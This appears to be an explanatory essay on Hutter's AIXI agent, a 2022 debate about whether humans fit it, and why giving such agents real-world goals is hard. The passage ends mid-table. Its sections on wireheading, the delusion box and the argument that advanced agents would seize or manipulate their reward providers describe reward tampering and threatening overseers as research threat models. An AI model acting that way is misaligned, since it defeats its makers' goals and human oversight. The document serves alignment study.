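# Do humans fit the AIXI model of an agent, and does it matter for AI alignment?

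## What is AIXI, and what is the dispute about people?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in the early 2000s. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every explanation of them that a computer program could express, gives simpler explanations more weight, and drops those that its experience contradicts. It then takes whichever action it expects to bring the most reward over the rest of its life. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it to study very great intelligence without the engineering details. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and much of the early work on it was about how people could give such an agent a goal of their choosing.

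That proved hard, even for goals that sound easy. But people care about things in the world all the time, such as a particular dog or diamonds. Something in their brains and upbringing makes them care. If people are roughly the same kind of agent as AIXI, the problem has been solved at least once. If they aren't, the difficulty might come from the model rather than the task. Alignment researchers disagree about which is true and whether the answer should change what anyone works on.

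### Some terms

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in inputs and produces actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a person. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment, and the inputs it receives from the environment are percepts. To predict the effects of its actions, an agent needs a world model, which is an internal account of how the environment works. A good world model usually includes latent objects, which the agent infers but never observes directly. For example, someone who sees brown patches (percepts) moving behind a fence infers a dog (a latent object).

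A reward is a number that the agent receives from outside as feedback, through its inputs, like a mark on an exam. A utility function is part of the agent's definition, and it assigns a number to each possible history or outcome. The agent tries to make the expected value of that number as high as possible, meaning its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A utility function can refer to facts that don't appear in the agent's inputs, such as the number of elephants alive in Botswana.

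Value specification is the problem of stating or instilling a chosen goal so that the agent pursues that goal and no substitute for it.

### Building the agent

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an agent and an environment that interact only by exchanging signals, in numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward. Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, connected by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

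So far, only the labels distinguish the agent from the environment. The reward also distinguishes them. Hutter includes it because humans will eventually be such a machine's environment, and they want to dictate to it what is good and bad, "not the other way round". Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move.

If the agent knew the environment's program, and there were finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, a big enough computer could list every way of behaving, run each one against the environment, and keep the one with the highest total reward. If the agent knew only the probabilities with which the environment responds, it would maximise the expected total reward. Hutter remarks that this is ordinary sequential decision theory in a different notation. Decision theory leaves open how to act without knowing those probabilities.

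AIXI predicts its percepts using a method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. Every program that could be producing the percepts counts as a hypothesis. Before any data come in, a program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, which is the chance that ℓ tosses of a fair coin would spell out that program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program starts at 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program at roughly one in a million. These weights are called the universal prior. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, connects it with two old maxims: Epicurus's, to keep every hypothesis the evidence allows, and Ockham's, to prefer the simplest. The prior fits both because it gives every program some weight and gives shorter programs more.

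The length of a hypothesis depends on the programming language it is written in. A hypothesis that takes a few bits in one language may take many more in another, and AIXI can be defined using any reasonable language.

AIXI's only world model is this weighted set of programs, and no part of it is labelled "dog" or "table". A program that predicts the percepts well may contain some structure that behaves as a dog does, but what exists is only implicit in the code, as Hutter notes in passing. Two programs that predict equally well could also divide the world into quite different objects. Most of the difficulty in specifying values for AIXI comes from this.

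AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the percept that arrived, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. A deterministic program's weight drops permanently to zero if the program output anything other than that percept, and is otherwise only rescaled. When Solomonoff's method is used only for prediction, its predictions are guaranteed to converge rapidly on the true probabilities if some computable process generates the data. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that acts. Hutter points out that the convergence covers only what follows from the actions the agent takes, while choosing well also requires accurate predictions about the actions it passes over.

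The last step is to choose. AIXI looks ahead through every sequence of actions and percepts up to the end of its life, averages the total reward over the programs that are still in play, and takes the first action of the best plan. In the simplest version, which Hutter gives in one line, the action in cycle k is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

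The symbols have these meanings:

- $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, the observation and the reward in cycle k.
- m is the last cycle of the agent's life, which the designer fixes in advance.
- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is a universal Turing machine, that is, a computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…a_m) is the string of percepts that q produces in response to the actions a₁ to a_m.
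- Σ is a sum over every possible value of what stands beneath it.
- max picks the highest value that any choice of action can reach, and arg max picks the action that reaches it.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a particular string of percepts, including those the agent has already received. The agent learns because the sum excludes programs that contradict its past percepts. The square brackets contain the total reward for that string from now until the end. The alternating max and Σ represent planning. The agent maximises over its possible actions and averages over the percepts that might follow, in chronological order, because it will see the result of each action before choosing the next. Chess programs look ahead in a similar way, alternating between their own moves and the opponent's.

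The weights in the formula do not sum to one, so strictly they are not probabilities. Dividing each weight by the total weight of the programs that fit the past would make them probabilities. That total is the same for every available action, so dividing by it would not change which action AIXI chooses.

### A small example

Suppose there are only two programs, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, and the agent has one action left. The programs' starting weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to one. The longer program has a quarter of the shorter one's weight because it is two bits longer.

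The agent can take action A, which gives a reward of 1 if the first program is the true environment and 0 if the second is, or action B, which gives a reward of 0.7 in either case.

| | First program (3 bits) | Second program (5 bits) | Expected reward at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Expected reward at weights 0.31 and 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Action B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

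At the starting weights A wins, by 0.8 to 0.7.

Suppose the agent receives an observation before it acts, and the first program gave that observation probability 0.1 while the second gave it 0.9. (These programs compute probabilities, whereas the formula above uses only deterministic programs. This loses no generality, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.) Multiplying each program's weight by the probability it gave the observation yields 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. The expected reward of A falls to about 0.31 while that of B stays at 0.7, so the agent now chooses B, even though the first program started with more weight because it is shorter.

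AIXI will give up immediate reward for information. This is the part of it that looks most like intelligence, but it doesn't show up in a one-step choice. Suppose the weights are still 0.31 and 0.69, but the agent has several cycles, with the same two actions available in each and only the rewards to learn from. Trying A once shows which program is correct, because a reward of 1 rules out the second and a reward of 0 rules out the first. With five cycles left, the agent does slightly better by taking B every time, for an expected total of 3.5 against 3.48 for trying A first. With six cycles left, it should try A first, for 4.27 against 4.2, even though A has a much lower expected reward in the next cycle. This exploration results from alternating averages and maxima, so nobody has to add a separate drive to explore.

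### What AIXI was for

Hutter complained that AI research had never defined its own problem. He argued that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, since a machine could search the whole game. It would not make driving a car or surviving in nature trivial, because nobody has written down exactly what doing those things well means. He proposed AIXI to supply the missing definition. Under this definition, intelligence means collecting a lot of reward across a very wide range of environments, and AIXI is the agent that does this best.

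In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) derived from the definition a measure of intelligence that should in principle apply to a person, a fly or a chatbot. They based it on rewards because a tester cannot count on a machine understanding instructions. Animal testers face the same problem. They cannot explain a task to a rat, so they give it food for the right behaviour and let it work out the task. Legg and Hutter concede that a score obtained this way does not separate solving the task from finding out what the task is.

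Hutter describes two possible worlds in which the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so no agent that starts out not knowing which world it is in can do well in both, however clever it is. Hutter proves that AIXI is best in a weaker sense, called Pareto optimality, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. He treats this as a minimum requirement on an optimal agent and argues for stronger claims about AIXI's optimality on other grounds.

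AIXI cannot be computed because its sum runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general method can identify which. Hutter describes the agent's actions as limit-computable, meaning that a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nothing would indicate when it had settled. He therefore calls AIXI a theory or a formal definition more than an algorithm.

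AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI. Before it begins, it searches through formal proofs for programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle it runs all of these programs for at most t steps each and takes the action output by the one that estimates the highest reward. Hutter argues that AIXItl is at least as intelligent, by his ordering, as any other agent within the same limits on length and time. It is computable in principle but not in practice, because each cycle takes computing time of order t·2^l. At l = 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, 2^l is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, well above the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

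Alignment researchers often use the name (usually spelt AIXI-tl) a little differently. Yudkowsky (2015), a founder of the field, describes it in an encyclopedia entry as an AIXI that considers only hypotheses about the world that fit within the limits l and t. Hutter's construction applies the limits to candidate agents, which need not contain anything recognisable as a hypothesis about the world. Confusing the two is harmless for most purposes, but it matters when someone proposes to search the programs inside AIXI-tl for the part that represents some object, because that proposal makes sense only on Yudkowsky's reading.

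Cruder approximations of AIXI can run on real computers. The best known in Hutter's 2012 survey, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the class of all programs with a far smaller class of predictors, and the exhaustive look-ahead with random sampling. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. These programs show that the scheme is coherent enough to work in a simplified form, but the dispute about people concerns the ideal version.

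### Three assumptions

Three features of the definition carry the dispute.

In AIXI the reward is a percept, a number that comes in on the same tape as the camera image. The agent's entire goal is to maximize the sum of these numbers, not to achieve what they were meant to track, such as winning at chess or pleasing the teacher. If an action would put high numbers on the tape without bringing about the thing they stand for, the formula favours that action, a result usually called wireheading. In a list of open questions about a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, Hutter guesses that the robot would probably not hack its own reward system, because it would soon die and lose future rewards, but he also raises the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more. A designer could replace the reward with a utility function about the world, but would then have to specify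 which parts of an unknown program count as, for example, diamond. Much of the dispute about people is over whether anything in a human brain plays the role of $r_k$, and whether a person's goal is to get more of it.

AIXI also stands outside its world. Its work tape is private, so the environment can send it percepts but cannot change how it computes. Yudkowsky's entry calls this arrangement Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. AIXI cannot form an accurate hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI is not computable. People, by contrast, are embedded agents, which means they are part of the world they reason about. A drug or a blow to the head can alter a person's reasoning, and the person can know this in advance and plan around it. Later researchers have written versions of AIXI that are part of their own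 world, but the dispute is about the original.

AIXI also has unlimited computing power. It stores its whole history and keeps every hypothesis that history hasn't ruled out. It never has to replace an exact concept with a rough one to save time. People have to do this constantly, and it is at least possible that their rough concepts have something to do with how they come to care about dogs.

The three assumptions don't have to be made together. AIXItl drops the third, but its reward is still a percept and its computation still happens outside the environment. It is therefore more realistic than AIXI in only one of the three respects, and apparently not the one that creates the trouble with goals.

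All three are idealisations, deliberate falsehoods that make a problem tractable. Nobody in the dispute thinks any of them is literally true of a brain or of a machine that anyone will build. Yudkowsky compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics course, which no real ball matches but which students must understand before they can handle real balls. The comparison is good but limited, because physicists have measured many balls and know roughly how much error the perfect sphere introduces. Nobody had a comparable check on AIXI as a model of how minds come to have goals, and people were the only obvious place to look for one.

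### The exchange of July 2022

In July 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner published an online essay urging his colleagues to ask how people manage whenever some part of the alignment problem seems hard. He had picked up the habit from another researcher, Quintin Pope. His main example was the project of designing an AI that would make as much diamond as possible. Writers on that project had turned almost immediately to variants of AIXI. Turner objected that they had given no good evidence that this was the place to look. Human minds that care about diamonds already exist, he argued, so there must be a causal explanation of how they came to care.

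The sharpest reply came from a commenter who had first argued the point with Turner in chat. The commenter summarised Turner's position as the claim that people do not fit the AIXI framework and yet solve the problem, so anyone who works only within the framework excludes the one case in which a solution is known to exist. Turner agreed that this was the kind of thing he would say. The commenter then rejected it on two grounds. First, the commenter argued that people do fit the formalism and are its easy case. If the human solution carried over to advanced AI, that would amount to finding that one can scan the programs in AIXI-tl for the concept of diamond and have it simply work. Second, the commenter said that nobody expects a real AI to look like AIXI-tl, which is a first concrete model to think with, and that the features that make it unrealistic are not the ones that make the problem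 hard.

In a comment below the essay, Turner mentioned further discussion with "bmk", evidently the author of this reply. Bmk is very probably Leo Gao, whom the AI research group EleutherAI names as one of its three founders. The commenter said that part of the reply came from a discussion at EleutherAI, and "bmk" appears as a handle in chat messages that the group reprinted in its account of its first year. Neither page explicitly identifies bmk as Gao, so it is safer to refer to the commenter by the handle.

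After more discussion with bmk, Turner added a note that narrowed his claim. He meant that the step from studying diamonds to studying AIXI-tl was unsupported as its proponents had written it, though a valid reason for it might exist. He kept his main point, that people contain working mechanisms for valuing things and that researchers were neglecting them. He also continued to ask how bmk could know that substituting AIXI-tl for a real mind was harmless.

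The exchange mixes two questions. One is whether the AIXI formalism describes people in a sense strong enough to be informative. Taken literally, it does not, because people have finite brains that are part of the world. bmk's claim must therefore be about a looser fit, and its interest depends on how loose. If the formalism could describe anything with inputs and outputs, it would describe people and thermostats alike, and the fit would reveal very little about how anyone comes to want a diamond.

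The other question is whether the difficulties of giving AIXI a goal apply to alignment in general or only to AIXI. Knowing whether people fit the model would not settle this. If people fit, they may still be its easy case, as bmk holds, and a method that works well enough in them could fail in a machine that is far more capable or searches much harder for ways to score highly. If people do not fit, the AIXI results could still apply to machines that resemble AIXI in whatever respect causes the difficulties. Turner, however, expected the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities to acquire their values by a process much closer to what happens in a person's lifetime than to anything in AIXI-tl.

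## Why is it hard to make an AIXI-like agent value things in the world?

Suppose someone wants an AIXI-like agent to make diamonds. Rewarding it for each diamond would give it an incentive to wirehead, meaning to seize control of the reward signal. A utility function about diamonds removes most of that incentive, but nobody knows a general way to specify which part of the agent's world model represents diamond. Even a specification that worked at first could fail when the agent revised its model of physics.

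### Controlling the reward

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau expressed the worry about cheating as an inequality. They add a "delusion box" to AIXI's environment, which is any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its inputs before they arrive. In practice, it might be the hardware that delivers the reward. Each action has two parts, one that acts on the ordinary environment and one that programs the box. The box initially passes all inputs through unchanged.

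Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone.

- If the agent sets the box to show a reward of 1, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is at least p.
- If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is at most p·r̄ + (1 − p).
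- Using the box is therefore better once p > p·r̄ + 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that one exists. The threshold rises to about 91% for an average reward of 0.9 and to certainty for an average of 1, so the argument doesn't show that an agent already earning the maximum reward has any reason to cheat. The agent could switch earlier than these figures suggest, because the calculation uses the assumptions most favorable to honest work.

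The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become confident that they do. They also assume that the rest of the environment can't read the box's program and that the agent can't die. They call their results "statements" and "arguments", and mostly don't claim to have proofs.

In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau drop the last assumption and let the environment rewrite the agent's program. This bears on Hutter's guess that a robot with AIXI for a brain would leave its reward system alone because hacking it would soon kill it. In the special case Ring and Orseau work through, the box changes only the reward, and the agent still receives all the other information it needs about the world. Its best policy is to fix the reward at 1 and put all remaining effort into survival. Such an agent would look after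 itself very well, unlike the laboratory rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains.

AIXI's goal is, by definition, its reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that agents that have to learn what their goal is can also end up pursuing the signal. Suppose people send an agent a large reward because they like something about the world, and the agent must work out what they liked. It might conclude that they liked the diamonds, or that they liked the sending of the reward. No observation can refute the second conclusion, because a reward is also sent every time people reward a diamond. An agent that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to send itself the reward.

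This argument needs assumptions too. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary, includes two about the agent's power. One is that the agent has a wide enough range of actions, which a program confined to a few simple moves would not have. The other is that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game, and the people guarding the reward would be the weaker player. The argument also requires that the agent not start with a strong bias towards the reading its makers intended, because it won't get one from the evidence later. AIXI is biased only towards short programs, and there is no obvious reason why the intended reading should be shorter.

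Hutter had become much more worried since his guess about the robot. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, he and Cohen wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

### Utility functions over histories

The simplest replacement for the reward is a utility function over observations, and it fails in the same way. Ring and Orseau's "goal-seeking" agent has no reward, only a rule for recognising success from its observations. It uses the box as soon as the box can show it success faster than it could achieve success by working. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to see diamonds through a webcam could meet that goal with pictures. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, Yudkowsky's entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, describes a hypothetical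 case in which such an agent builds a second machine to seize the webcam and show it diamonds all day.

Ring and Orseau found one agent that mostly avoids using the delusion box. Its goal is knowledge, meaning observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and it can learn nothing from observations it programmed itself. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. But it avoids the box because of its particular goal, so the result doesn't carry over to an agent designed to make diamonds.

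A utility function can also take the agent's actions into account, so the designer could penalise actions that look like tampering. Alex Mennen considered this option in a 2012 post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, and wasn't impressed. The function still depends only on what the agent sees and does, so the penalty has to cover every form of tampering, and the agent will exploit any gap.

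In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) worked out when functions of this type define an agent. Their version of AIXI accepts any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts, with or without rewards. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines the utility of the whole history to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best plan. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward only the first time it presses a button, and pressing at time t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing at time 10 earns 0.9 and at time 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. Mennen had described almost the same problem thirteen years earlier.

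A utility function also has to give a value to unfinished histories, because some programs in AIXI's mixture predict percepts for a while and then stop. The reward version of AIXI leaves this choice implicit. One reading treats the stop as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has a one-half chance of ending everything and otherwise gives 2. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always taking action 1 is then worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. A designer could instead ignore programs once they stop and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Always taking action 2 would then be worth 2, and the agent would choose it.

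Wyeth and Hutter propose a third reading, in which the stop represents ignorance about what comes next and the agent assumes the worst. They admit that the mathematics does not justify that much pessimism.

Their work lets a designer choose AIXI's goal, but only from functions of the agent's history. They remark in a footnote that this wider class of goals may also suit human cognition better. Someone who wants diamonds must still write a function that scores histories by how many diamonds they contain, and the theory doesn't show how to do that.

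Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, suggested giving the agent a pool of candidate utility functions instead of a single one, and a rule that assigns each a probability based on the agent's history so far. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over both the candidates and the possible futures. People would only have to make sure that the pool contained a good function and that the rule would come to give it a high probability.

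But the agent can exploit a bad rule. *Value learners & wireheading*, a later online post, describes the agent as scoring each future with the probabilities that the candidates would have in that future. The agent can therefore gain by influencing its own evidence. Suppose a teacher's answer will decide between a hard goal, on which the agent expects to score 0.3, and an easy one, on which it expects to score 1. If the rule accepts any recorded answer as evidence, the agent can expect a score of 1 by forging the answer "easy". To prevent this, the rule must distinguish a teacher's real answer from a forged one, so the designer must again try to specify something in the world.

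### Utility functions over the agent's model

Mennen's own proposal was to let the utility function see the hypotheses. In AIXI's formula, the program q and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never observes. He therefore moved the goal inside the sum over programs:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} u(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

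The symbols are the same as in the original formula, except that the utility function u replaces the total reward. If the agent plans to feed its webcam fake pictures, the programs that fit this plan describe worlds with fake pictures and no extra diamonds, so u gives them a low score despite what the agent sees.

The two types of function are less distinct than they look. Over a finite life, the average of u across the programs that fit a complete history is itself a function of that history, so an agent of Mennen's type could be rewritten as one with a utility function over histories. The practical difference is in what the designer has to write. A designer who scores histories directly must foresee the tricks. Scoring hypotheses instead lets the designer rely on the agent's own understanding of the tricks, but the designer must then be able to read the hypotheses. Mennen says that u only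 has to compute everything that happens in a given program and decide how desirable it is, but most of the remaining difficulty is in doing that.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already built a small example of an agent that values things in the world. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them but believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they actually were, which he could judge only from his mental model. His agent likewise learns a model first, then computes utility from what is in the model.

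Hibbard's toy world contains three switches, each on or off. The agent sees two of them, and its goal is to make one of its actions match "the environment variable that is not observed". It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite what it sees. During a training period, it notices that its two observations repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two switches have only four possible states, too few to produce a seven-step cycle on their own, so the agent infers a third switch, a latent object. When it turns the delusion box on and then off again, the cycle has usually advanced as if the box had never been on, so the agent can infer that the switches keep changing while the box hides them.

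Hibbard then proves that this agent won't use the box. At each step there is a 1% chance that one switch does something unexpected, so the agent has to keep watching to predict the hidden switch. If it blinds itself, its guesses and its expected score get steadily worse.

Hibbard acknowledges that he supports this result with examples and has no theorem about a broad class of agents. The agent's interest in honest observation also depends on the 1%, because in a fully predictable world it would have nothing more to learn once its model was right. The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard remarks in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

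More important for AIXI, the designer's description has to match something in the learned model. "The variable that is not observed" works because the model contains exactly one such variable. The goal would fail if there were none and be ambiguous if there were two. Hibbard accepts that his method is impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment. He expects designers to know enough about the real world to specify a goal such as keeping a man called John Smith healthy, with pictures and text to identify him. He assumes that some algorithm will match this description to the model.

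Matching is also easier in the toy example than it would be in AIXI, because Hibbard replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a single model, a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a list of variables, with a rule for how each depends on the others a moment before. Anyone can find the hidden switch by reading the list, but this wouldn't work for an arbitrary program, which has no such list.

### The diamond problem

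In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Yudkowsky asked for a program that, given vast computing power, would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. He chose diamond because it has an exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and an atom counts as carbon if its nucleus has six protons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way.

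Human values are complicated, and that alone might explain a failure to give them to a machine. Diamond doesn't have that complication, so if it is still hard to make a machine value diamond, some of the difficulty must come from elsewhere.

Yudkowsky simplified the problem further with an "unreflective" version, in which the agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a computer that nothing in the world can affect, and meets no other agents like itself. He thinks the main remaining difficulty is ontology identification, which means tying the goal to the right things in a world model whose form nobody knows in advance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that diamonds were a much easier goal than the ones people really care about.

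The Arbital entry distinguishes two things an agent's designers may not know. The first is what diamonds are ultimately made of, since protons consist of quarks and quarks might consist of something else. The second is how the agent's model represents the physics, which they may not know even if they understand the physics perfectly. AIXI-tl's designers would face the second problem in full, because they would know the meaning only of each program's predicted percepts, which have to match the bits from the webcam. A program might contain an atom-by-atom model of the Earth in a format that nobody can decode.

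The entry also describes a hypothetical case that is worse than an unfamiliar format. A program predicts the webcam well because it simulates another universe, where an advanced civilisation has evolved and is trying to guess AIXI's next percepts. To count the real diamonds, the utility function would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if someone there had already counted them.

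Suppose the designers allow only hypotheses they can read. The entry describes one such agent, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, as physicists might have imagined them around 1900. Each carbon atom is represented by the number 6, followed by a list of its bonds. The utility function counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. This would apparently work if the world consisted of such atoms.

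The real world follows quantum physics. When AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses include that possibility. Its simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. The entry leaves open what the agent would do as a result, but the agent probably wouldn't fill our universe with diamonds.

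### Ways to find the diamonds

The entry discusses several possible fixes. One is to restrict the hypotheses to a readable language that can still describe almost anything, such as Hibbard's dynamic Bayesian networks. If diamonds are a natural category for describing the world in that language, the best hypothesis should already contain the category, and the designers would only need to find its label. But the most natural way to describe our world in that language might be as a machine running some other program. The diamonds would then be inside that program, and just as hard to find as before.

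If the agent's model of the world were written in a readable language, designers could search it for diamonds by their structure. They would look for carbon atoms, described as small things made of three kinds of part, six of each, and joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The search could run again whenever the model changed, which makes this the most promising of the ideas for an agent that keeps learning. But the designers would have to guess how the model will represent protons and bonds before it exists.

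They could also show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever caused them. A picture has many causes, including the camera and the person who chose the subject, so the agent might settle on the wrong one. The entry also describes a risk, which it credits to Christiano, that a distant superintelligence could run many simulated copies of the agent, each with the same evidence as the original. An agent that considers this possibility may conclude that the most likely cause of its pictures is whatever the superintelligence chose as the cause.

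When a description fits several things, the agent could ask its programmers, but it would have to know what a programmer is. If its definition says that programmers consist of carbon atoms, and it now finds only quantum fields, it can no longer identify the people it was supposed to ask. An unsigned comment below the entry reasonably replies that the process that first taught the agent to recognise programmers could teach it again under the new physics. Another calls the whole problem an artefact of the diamond example.

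The remaining idea is to give the agent a world model with several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when choosing the alloy, and knows that both describe the same object. If the agent kept a "diamond" level above the physics, it could revise its model of physics without losing its concept of a diamond. According to the entry, nobody had proposed a formal theory of how to reason with such multi-level models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

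None of these repairs settles the borderline cases. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that learned about carbon before it learned about neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, and its old goal doesn't contain the answer. Yudkowsky's definition covers this case because he already knew about neutrons. He compares this decision to asking how much a chimpanzee counts as a person, which depends partly on facts and partly on what someone cares about.

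The entry acknowledges that ontology identification may be easier to avoid in practice than other alignment problems. If the agent's model changed slowly and its programmers could read the changes, they could reconnect the goal by hand each time. The entry also warns that trouble could start well before the agent learns any new physics, because a realistic agent will often find more efficient ways to represent what it already knows.

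### When the physics changes

Turner used a variant of AIXI to show how a goal can fail when it depends on one description of the world. The agent takes its 50 most likely hypotheses, searches the work tape of each for atomic representations of diamond, and counts them. Unlike AIXI-atomic, it can come to believe in quantum physics. Once it does, the atomic hypotheses drop out of the top 50 and the search finds nothing. Every plan then scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer making diamonds to doing anything else. Turner contrasted this with physicists, who still care about their friends after learning quantum mechanics.

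The cut-off at 50 causes the agent's indifference. Without the cut-off, the agent fails in a different and arguably worse way. Suppose it searches all of its hypotheses but can still recognise only atomic diamonds. It starts with a weight of 0.9 on atomic physics and 0.1 on a newer theory. If it then sees evidence that favours the newer theory by a million to one, the odds on atomic physics fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000,000, which lowers its weight to about 0.000009.

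The agent can choose between two plans. Plan X makes 100 diamonds if atoms are basic and none otherwise. Plan Y makes 60 if atoms are basic and 1,000 if the newer theory is true, but the search can't detect those 1,000.

| | Expected diamonds the agent counts, before the evidence | After the evidence | After the evidence, with Turner's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.000009 × 100 = 0.0009 | 0 |
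| Plan Y | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0.000009 × 60 = 0.00054 | 0 |

The agent still picks X, even though it is almost certain that X will make no diamonds, and anyone who could read both theories would expect about 1,000 from Y. More evidence won't help, because the weight on atomic physics multiplies both scores equally. X scores higher unless that weight is exactly zero, in which case the agent would be indifferent.

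According to the Arbital entry, an agent that gives the newer theory no probability will behave identically to one that believes the theory but assigns the same utility to everything in it. In the example, the agent's beliefs no longer guide it towards diamonds, even though they are as good as the evidence allows.

### Translating a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis. He noted that AIXI escapes it, because its goal refers only to percepts, and percepts keep the same form whatever the agent believes about physics. He rejected that way out because a reward is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may manipulate it. So a goal about the signal survives any discovery but invites cheating, and a goal about the world discourages cheating but may not survive a discovery.

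De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Suppose the models have different lists of possible states, and only the old states have utilities. De Blanc looks for a map from each new state to the old state it most resembles, or to a mixture of several. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

The map has to be based on how the models behave, since the names of the states mean nothing. De Blanc fits two maps at the same time, one in each direction. To test them, he translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. He runs the same test in the other direction, and also compares what each model expects the agent to see. A program starts with random maps and improves them in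 small steps.

De Blanc tried it on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. At first it believes the corridor has four cells, and then it learns that there are five. The first two rows below show de Blanc's best result from ten runs, rounded. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the old third cell.

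| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell it maps to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility, if the goal was old cell 4 (the right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, if the goal had been old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

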